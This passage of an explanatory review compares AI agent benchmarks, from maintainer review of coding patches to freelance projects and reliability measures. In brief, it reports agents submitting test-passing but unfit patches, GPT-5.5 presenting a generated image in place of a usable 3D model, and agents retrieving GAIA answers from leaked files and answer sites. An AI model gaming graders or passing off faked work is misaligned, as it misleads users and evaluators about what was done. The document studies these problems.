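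Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do the job. With Claude Opus 4, more of the rejected patches had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. It had 63 passing patches in the study, against 60 for Opus 4, so a buyer who looked only at the test results would have underestimated the improvement. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, but its code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

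An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), describes in more detail what passing patches lacked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, which researchers had also used in a trial of developers' productivity. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points at 95% confidence.

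The researchers then read 15 of the agent's patches themselves, after excluding attempts in which it had found the human solution on GitHub. They judged none of the 15 ready to merge. The table shows how often each problem occurred.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
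| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from errors in the main function, these problems were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. One task shows why. The agent had to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji counts as one character. The 26 hidden tests covered emoji, Hindi text and negative positions, but none checked whether the agent had documented the function or written its own tests.

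A patch that isn't ready to merge may still save time. The researchers estimated that the four passing patches needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task. They called these estimates very rough, and the 26 minutes doesn't include the time a programmer would spend instructing the agent.

The finding of zero acceptable patches is compatible with the March 2026 result, though it looks worse. In the later study, maintainers accepted about 39% of passing patches before adjustment. At that rate, all four passing patches in the earlier study would be rejected about 14% of the time. The earlier tasks were also much larger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the later study. All four patches also lacked adequate tests, which the later study did not require.

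### A chance to revise

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that their projects normally run on proposed changes. The researchers think better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems, such as code that ignores a project's conventions, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

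According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a twofold or tenfold gap would soon close. At that rate, a sevenfold gap would take about 8 to 17 months to close. But this assumes that acceptance improves as fast as test results do, which the study couldn't establish.

Merge rates in working projects can be much higher than those in the study. *Pomona* (2026) reports that one team at Bloomberg accepted 32 of the 39 small code changes that an internal agent submitted over three months, including 28 without further commits from the reviewers. Most of the changes fixed violations of a style checker's rules, and a team member decided when the agent should produce each one. An agent should get better results when a team chooses suitable jobs for it than when it takes every task in a benchmark.

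A merge doesn't guarantee quality either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 73.5% of the AI pull requests it covered, many of which introduced new problems that a code checker could detect. Projects also leave pull requests unmerged for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analysed 8,106 AI bug-fix pull requests and found that the reasons for not merging included workflow and timing problems as well as failed tests and incomplete fixes.

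### Why this gap doesn't prove overfitting

If a grader ignores readability and documentation, work can pass the tests and still not be accepted, even when nobody has optimised for the benchmark. Training could widen this gap. METR suggested in 2025 that rewarding agents only for passing tests might make them better at work a program can grade than at other work.

A developer could check for overfitting to the tests by having maintainers review passing patches from the same model before and after training on test-based rewards. If the later version passed more tests but maintainers accepted a smaller share of its passing patches, that would be good evidence of overfitting. GPT-5's results are much weaker evidence. Its code may have been worse because of how OpenAI trained it, but a difference in style between two companies' models would produce the same results.

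### Building review standards into the benchmark

METR doesn't appear to have repeated its study with models from 2026. SWE-bench Verified is now a poor choice for comparing trends, because its scores have almost no room left to rise. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks independently, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026 and no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Some newer benchmarks include review standards in their grading, which is quicker than hiring maintainers to review every new model's work.

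Senior SWE-Bench, made by the data company Snorkel AI, Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports two scores for the same work. An agent gets a "basic" solve if its code passes all the tests, and a "tasteful" solve if the code also meets standards for quality, conciseness and fit with the project. A judge that Snorkel AI calibrated against human reviewers compares the code with an expert's solution. The last column below divides the tasteful rate by the basic rate.

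| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of passing work that is tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1% | 6.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% | 2.1% | 22% |

Much of the passing work from these 2026 models therefore still falls short of the quality standards. From one Google Flash model to the next, the gap grew from 15.8 to 29.5 points, but the share of passing work that met the standards rose slightly. This resembles the pattern in METR's study, although with about 95 tasks the change in share could easily be due to chance.

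In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place with 33 tasteful solutions each, a tasteful rate of 34.7%. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that these solutions covered 55 different tasks, and that all three models succeeded on only 13 of them. Agents with equal scores can therefore differ greatly in which tasks they do well.

FrontierCode, from the company behind the coding agent Devin, has more detailed standards. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. Maintainers divide the requirements into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and less important quality requirements. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weights of the requirements it meets.

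Several of the checks deal with problems that ordinary tests miss:

- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code. They have to fail there, or they wouldn't have caught the bug.
- Limits on files and changed lines penalise an agent that rewrites unrelated code.
- A language model adapts the hidden tests to the function names the agent chose, so a valid solution doesn't fail because of a name.
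- Another language model reviews the code's readability and style.

In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through a new helper function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was correct, but if someone later changed where the helper sends its messages, the warning would be split in two. The maintainer had made this fault a blocker, so the solution scored zero. Another reviewer might have merged it and fixed those lines afterwards.

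When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues claim 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same announcement the figure covers only wrong solutions accepted, and the comparison is only with SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that also gives zero to runs in which the agent used the internet unfairly. Epoch AI takes its scores from the benchmark's makers, so they are not an independent check.

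A harder version followed in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives eight models' scores on both versions. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, while the other six lost between 19 and 27 points. Harder tasks tend to lower weaker models' scores more, as the new ImageNet images did, so these drops don't show that anyone had tuned a model to the earlier version. Difficulty alone is a weaker explanation for the model SWE-2's fall from third place to sixth, but the new version also covers more kinds of work, and SWE-2 may be worse at those.

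FrontierCode's scores would be easier to interpret with a human baseline like METR's 47 patches. In 80% of the new version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found faults in the merged code. Some human patches that passed a real review might therefore fail the benchmark. If merged human patches scored 70% on the same tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% would be about two thirds of the human result.

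## How agents do on paid professional work

Most paid computer work isn't code, so it has no maintainer to review it. To test agents on this work, researchers have collected jobs that clients paid professionals to do, given agents the same instructions, and had people compare the agents' work with the professionals'.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 240 professional projects. The team, mainly from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, bought most of them from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. The projects had taken the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and the median price was $200. The researchers published ten projects and keep the other 230 private.

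The benchmark excludes work that involves talking to the client, joining a team or waiting weeks to see the result. It also excludes content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects. Most of the remaining projects are in video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture, with some in web development, games and data analysis. The benchmark's main score, the automation rate, therefore doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that an agent can do. Excluding writing lowers the rate compared with a random sample of jobs, while excluding work with clients probably raises it.

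### One apartment, 22 hours

In one project, a client wants a bathroom redesigned and an apartment furnished. The agent gets a scanned floor plan, photos of the bathroom and some extra measurements. It must deliver three bathroom designs, each with at least three rendered views, a board of materials and an editable 3D model. The client also wants six furniture layouts, plans of the lighting, electrical outlets and floors for the chosen layout, and a clean scale copy of the original floor plan. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, puts the professional's time at 22 hours.

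An evaluator reads the brief, looks through both the professional's files and the agent's, and rates the agent's work on a three-point scale:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the work, because it meets the brief less well than the professional's or is of much lower quality.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A reasonable client would accept it, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's.

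Three evaluators rate each piece of work and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects rated 2 or 3. Evaluators don't penalise an agent for small flaws if the professional's work has similar ones, but a serious fault in one file can make the whole project fail. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, so a client would have had no use for it.

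The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence of accurate grading. They reviewed every piece of work that evaluators had accepted, then regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongly rejected work. But finding no errors in 50 projects only rules out an error rate above 5.8%, with 95% confidence. If evaluators had wrongly rejected work at that rate, the best score at launch would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

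### From six projects to 99

The table shows the best results at each stage, with percentages converted into numbers of projects.

| Results published | Agent or model | Projects accepted | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
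| By November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% |
| By November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

At launch, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and interactive charts. Manus's six successful projects were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

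Early reports of the July results, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. That score equals 35 successes out of 218, while the later 15.8% matches 38 out of 240. Evaluators therefore seem to have accepted three of the remaining 22 projects.

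IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that by October the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic could do passable work on about a fifth of the projects. The score then nearly doubled. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, gives the leaderboard of 10 November, a day after Anthropic announced Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects, up from 43 for Fable 5.1, which was released about ten weeks earlier.

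Scale Labs' official leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, doesn't give margins of error. If the projects are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points for a score of 2.5%, 5 for 15.8% and 6 for 41.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, so they are effectively tied, but Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be due to chance.

All the final scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so they seem to include the ten public projects, although Scale Labs says it uses only the 230 private ones for scoring. This makes little difference to the top scores. Even if Fable 5.2 succeeded on all ten public projects, it would still have completed 38.7% of the private ones.

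The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months, which fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. Welingelichte Kringen points out that this pace can't last, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

### Better tools between rounds

The test setup changed along with the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous setup for the July tests than Mazeika and colleagues used at launch.

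| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | One hour by default in the team's computer-use scaffold | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Scaffold | Manus and ChatGPT agent in their own products, other models in a basic desktop or command-line scaffold | Claude Code or Codex with control of a desktop |
| Software | Standard tools and generators for images, speech and video | More than 30 professional applications |
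| Review | Mostly left to the agent | A second agent criticises the work and the first revises it |

Brand and Burnham suspected that the original setup made the models look worse than they were. But the team had already lengthened the time limit and added software before it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which completed only nine projects, so those improvements can't have been enough by themselves.

Nobody has published results for an older model in the July setup, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 came from the model. The Center found the second agent especially useful, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Scaffolds can matter a lot in other professional work too. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The difference is eight tasks out of 101,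 so some of it could be chance.

Comparisons within the July round are more informative. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same added tools, and Fable 5 completed 18 more projects. Its spending limit was three times as high, but its tokens also cost more, and the Center chose the limits so that most attempts would finish, so most of the difference is probably due to the model. Welingelichte Kringen mentions a 24-hour limit and a budget for the November results as well, but not whether the scaffold had changed since July.

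Higher spending also affects whether a client would save money. At launch, an attempt cost $2.34 on average. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with the professionals' mean price of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would be about $360. Actual spending is below the limit, but the client would also have to pay someone to check which projects were acceptable.

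### The same models on coding tests

Models that fail most freelance projects do very well on SWE-bench Verified. The first three coding scores in the table come from CAISI's tests. The fourth is from Vals AI, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 87.1% |
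| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 95.0% |

The contrast shows that a high coding score doesn't mean an agent can do computer work in general. The coding scores may still be accurate, because most of the projects test different abilities, and a good programmer with no design training would also fail most of them. For example, an architect's drawing has to match a photo, and an animated character has to move in time with the voice-over. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't check this kind of work visually.

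The contrast also doesn't show that progress was slower on freelance work, because the odds of success rose by similar factors on both benchmarks. Opus 4.6 solved about 3.8 SWE-bench tasks for every one it failed, and Fable 5 solved 19, a roughly fivefold increase. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds rose from 0.043 to 0.19, or about 4.3-fold, though the change of scaffold makes this figure uncertain. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index would produce this pattern for two benchmarks with the same slope but very different difficulty.

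Some coding benchmarks are as hard for agents as freelance work. Opus 5.5 scored 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, which requires changes to several files at once, according to results listed on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page. The same model completed 21.3% of the freelance projects. The gap between coding benchmark scores and freelance results therefore depends on the benchmark chosen.

Scores for coding and professional work can also change independently for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on a coding benchmark after Anthropic rereleased it with a stricter cybersecurity filter, which sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Its results on professional services hardly changed.

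A fairer comparison would use only the programming projects in the Remote Labor Index. Welingelichte Kringen reports that agents often fail these too, but gives no success rate.

### Three other tests of professional work

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US output. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a customer's quote from a price spreadsheet. Mercor's APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Agents' Last Exam, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ranges from option pricing to circuit-board design.

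| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Real projects, mostly from freelancers | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, and language models helped make them harder | Modelled on professional workflows in 55 sub-industries |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours | Not stated |
| Grading | People compare the work with a professional's | People compare the work with a professional's | A language model checks a list of facts | Programs check against hidden answers |
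| Private tasks | 230 of 240 | 1,100 of 1,320 | None of 480 | A private pool that rotates into the public set |
| Top score | 41.3% (November 2026) | 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) |

The top scores can't be ranked against one another because the dates, tasks and graders all differ. Only the Remote Labor Index consists mainly of work that a client paid for, and Brand and Burnham consider it slightly more realistic for this reason. They also note that APEX-Agents may no longer represent ordinary work after its creators deliberately made the tasks harder.

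Another problem with GDPval is that some of its tasks are getting easier with time. About 5% ask for a forecast or analysis of a period that has since passed. An agent with web access can now, for example, look up what happened in the energy market in early 2025 instead of predicting it.

APEX-Agents is the least private of these benchmarks because all its tasks are public. Agents' Last Exam plans to release new public tasks about every six months and to score its official leaderboard on private ones. But each result listed for version 1.1 corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 122, the size of the public set, so these results still come from public tasks.

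Scores also depend on the grader. The Center for AI Safety built a language-model judge to test whether it could replace human evaluators. The judge opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The Center adjusted it until its acceptance rate on four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%, but it accepted far too much work from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. Human evaluators had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the judge accepted.

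The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them. The Center thinks the judge failed because checking a 3D model requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. Grading is easier for the language model that APEX-Agents uses, since about 90% of the tasks end in a text answer that it can check against specific facts.

### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

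In February 2026, evaluators preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a professional's on 60% of GDPval tasks and rated the two equal on another 14%. Opus 4.6, then the best model on the Remote Labor Index, matched the professional on 4% of projects. Both benchmarks use human judges and count ties as successes, so the scoring rule explains little of the gap.

The two benchmarks' results probably differ mostly because they test different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and its tasks usually end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Mazeika and colleagues excluded most writing because models were already good at it, and kept projects that people have to look at or listen to.

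Length is a less convincing explanation, although Brand and Burnham think it contributes. The Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long the professionals had taken and found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Agents couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. METR's time horizons therefore don't suit this kind of work, because they are based on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer.

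The software available to the agents may also affect the results. The scaffolds run on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't work, so agents have to use less capable substitutes. Agents don't have this handicap on a GDPval task that ends in a spreadsheet.

A firm that mainly writes reports would underestimate how well agents could do its work if it looked only at the Remote Labor Index, and an animation studio would overestimate it if it looked only at GDPval.

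### Work with the context removed

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not mean that AI could replace the people who do the work. In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets one complete set of instructions, works alone and submits one result. In most jobs, people ask what the client wants, show a draft and revise it after feedback. They also have to know the company's policies and what colleagues are doing.

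APEX-Agents resembles office work a little more closely. Its agents have to find what is relevant among duplicate files, half-finished documents and material from unrelated clients. The Remote Labor Index gives agents only what the project needs, but Brand and Burnham consider this fairly realistic for freelancers, who often know little about a client's business.

In terms of the earlier two-skill example, these benchmarks measure *a*, the ability to complete a fully specified task, across a much wider range of work than SWE-bench does. They still provide little evidence about *b*, the ability to handle what the instructions leave out. Brand and Burnham expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but mostly for separate tasks that professionals can delegate to them. Professionals would then spend less time producing work and more time planning it and checking the results.

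Epoch AI later tried agents on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the two highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one of them Fable 5.2, the leader on the Remote Labor Index. The result is consistent with Brand and Burnham's objection, although all six models could also fail a strict enough standard on tasks that need no context.

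### Catching up or tuning

The fast rise on the Remote Labor Index could mean that agents' general abilities are catching up with their scores on older benchmarks, or that developers have begun to tune agents to this kind of test too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, takes the first view and reads the July results as a sign that AI's economically useful abilities are growing faster than people can find new advantages over it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose model had the top score.

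The benchmark's design supports him, because an agent can't have memorised private projects and there is no test suite that bad work could pass. People check the files, and they noticed that GPT-5.5 had faked its bathroom picture. The gains also go beyond one company. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 17.1% of the projects, so three developers now have models that score about four times as high as the best one in February.

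But private tasks don't prevent a developer from practising on similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each piece of past work. At that price, 1,000 comparable projects would cost $41,000, far less than a developer would usually pay for 1,000 training tasks. The developer could then train a model to imitate the professionals' work or to score well with an automatic judge. The Center's experience suggests that such a judge would reward a lot of work that clients would refuse.

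There is no direct evidence that any developer has optimised its agents for the Remote Labor Index, but developers do seem to focus on some of the kinds of work it covers. One Useful Thing's newsletter post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes code and video creation as areas where AI development has focused, and video is a large category in the index. Training an agent to make videos would raise its score without improving its legal research, for example, but it would also help anyone who wants a video. Practising for a benchmark matters less to clients when the benchmark's tasks are closer to real jobs.

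Fable 5.2's jump deserves the same suspicion as Poolside's 20-point gain over a weekend, which turned out to come from published solutions. Better vision is a plausible innocent explanation. Many of the earlier failures happened because agents couldn't see what was wrong with their work, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements. A model that can spot a misplaced wall or a garbled caption might turn many near misses into acceptable projects at once.

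Evaluators may also be missing more faults. They aim to spend no more than 20 minutes on each piece of work, which was plenty when most of it was obviously bad. Mazeika and colleagues predicted that evaluators would take longer and agree less often as the work improved. The team's original practice of double-checking every success takes much more effort with 99 successes than with six.

Agents' Last Exam uses different tasks from the Remote Labor Index and grades them automatically, yet Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon rank in the same order on both. Their scores on Agents' Last Exam are roughly twice as high. The shared ranking suggests that the two benchmarks measure something in common, but three models with similar scores are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 is not on the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard. If it leads there by a similar margin, tuning to freelance projects becomes a less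 likely explanation for its jump.

The Center for AI Safety could also buy a new set of projects, half from the present categories and half from categories it has never used, and test Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on all of them in the same scaffold. If Fable 5.2 did much better than Fable 5.1 in both halves, that would support the view that general ability is catching up. If it did better only in the familiar categories, that would suggest specialised training, though the improvement would still matter to clients who buy that kind of work.

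## Reliability in use compared with benchmark scores

A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day needs to know how often the agent will succeed again after succeeding once. An average score doesn't measure this. Suppose two agents both score 90%. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the other one. If a tester runs every task eight times, the first agent succeeds all eight times on about 43% of the tasks (0.9 to the eighth power), and the second does so on 90%.

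*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the rate at which an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, to measure how consistently agents succeed. To estimate it, a tester runs each task at least k times, calculates the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and averages these shares across tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the task's share for pass^2 is 60%.

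In tau-bench, a language model plays a customer asking a company for something, such as a refund. The agent has to follow the company's rules and change its records correctly, and the grader compares the final database with the correct result. GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, completed fewer than half the tasks on average. In the retail part of the benchmark, its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight attempts, was below 25%.

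If a user has eight different jobs, chosen at random, each agent in the example has a 43% chance of succeeding at all eight. The second agent's consistency helps only users who repeat the same jobs.

### Twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, turned their four parts of reliability into twelve measures.

| Part | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end in the same result, use the same mix of actions, take those actions in the same order, and cost about the same |
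| Robustness | How much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination), and a combined measure called the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks no rules, and how serious the violations are when it does |

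Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The team used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. It also used 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. According to the paper, the team ran each task five times, tried five rewordings, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, it asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

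Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the request was reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. The researchers' main conclusion is that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA.

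Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* combines the results from both benchmarks. These are three of its 15 agents:

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency of results | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

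### What the reliability score rewards

The Princeton score measures how consistent an agent's results are, which is different from reliability in the field. For each task, consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 1 again if it always fails. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists one agent with 12.9% accuracy and another with 79.2%, both with a consistency of 0.84. The first agent fails most tasks every time, which is useful to know, but few users would call that agent reliable.

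Rabanser and colleagues designed the overall reliability score so that an agent can't earn a high score just by being accurate. They didn't fully succeed, because the score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and the Brier score they use for predictability depends on accuracy. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that reported 80% confidence on every task would have a Brier score of 0.46 at 16.7% accuracy and 0.81 at 74.6%. That increase is almost as large as the one in the table, even though the agent's confidence would still not indicate which tasks it will fail.

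About three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the least accurate and the most reliable agent comes from predictability. Discrimination is a better guide than predictability to whether users can trust an agent's confidence. It is the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 means that its confidence doesn't help users tell successes from failures. The most accurate agent scores only 0.54, so checking only the work it was least sure of would miss almost as many mistakes as checking at random.

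### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

The Princeton score can also make progress look smaller than a user would find it. On Princeton University's *taubench airline* pages, accuracy rises from 60.3% for GPT-5.2 to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, while consistency rises only from 0.795 to 0.829.

These figures match three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five that the paper describes. If there were three, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 47 of 78 runs and had mixed results on six tasks, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62 runs and had mixed results on five. The number of tasks solved in all three runs must then have risen from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19, taking pass^3 from 46–50% to 69–73%. That gain is at least as large as the gain in accuracy, and would be a big improvement for an airline that wanted the same request handled correctly every time.

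There are only 26 tasks, so a change in one or two would noticeably alter these results. Some of the gain may also come from reasoning effort, since the Princeton team tested GPT-5.2 with medium effort as a separate entry.

GPT-5.5 is much less consistent on GAIA than on tau-bench's airline tasks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model gives an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.60 on GAIA. Two runs of the same GAIA task would end differently about 25 to 30% of the time, compared with about 13% for the airline tasks. The researchers think consistency is easier on tau-bench because it offers a limited set of actions, whereas an agent on the open web can approach a task in many ways.

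### Corrections and objections

The preprint understated agents' consistency because an error in its formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded in four of five runs or in two. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes in five runs and 0.04 for two. The preprint's consistency range of 0.30 to 0.75 is therefore out of date, and the current tracker lists 0.55 to 0.87.

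The team also found three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers. One file contained the solution, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the questions and answers. The researchers closed these routes and fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. They say the general trend remained after the corrections, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than the models before them.

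An outside reviewer on the website PREreview recommended the preprint but questioned its equal weighting of different measures. A bank, for example, would care far more about a wrong payment than about an unpredictable computing bill. The reviewer also doubted that an agent's own report of its confidence is a good way to measure predictability, and pointed out that the language model judging the harm may be unreliable.

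The results may also depend on the scaffold, since the Princeton team used only one for each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that switching among tau-bench's four original scaffolds changed the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. On their own data-collection benchmark, GPT-4o ranked fifth by average score but scored zero in its worst case, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell below 0.787.

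In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons they could be wrong. One is that their choice of measures is partly subjective. Another is that reliability could stop mattering once agents are accurate enough, though they think unsupervised, high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. At 10,000 requests a day, an agent would fail ten times a day at the lower rate and once every ten days at the higher one.

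They also concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last. But measuring progress in tenfold reductions also makes the gap with accuracy look smaller. Between the least accurate and the most reliable agent on the tracker, the failure rate falls from 83.3% to 25.4%, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13. Counted this way, reliability improves about three quarters as much as accuracy. This compares two agents, not two dates, so it doesn't estimate the trend.

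### Developers who thought they were faster

The Princeton results still come from benchmarks. In real use, a person often checks the agent's work before it takes effect, which is why coding assistants became popular while they were still unreliable. Data from real use therefore measure how well the agent and the person perform together.

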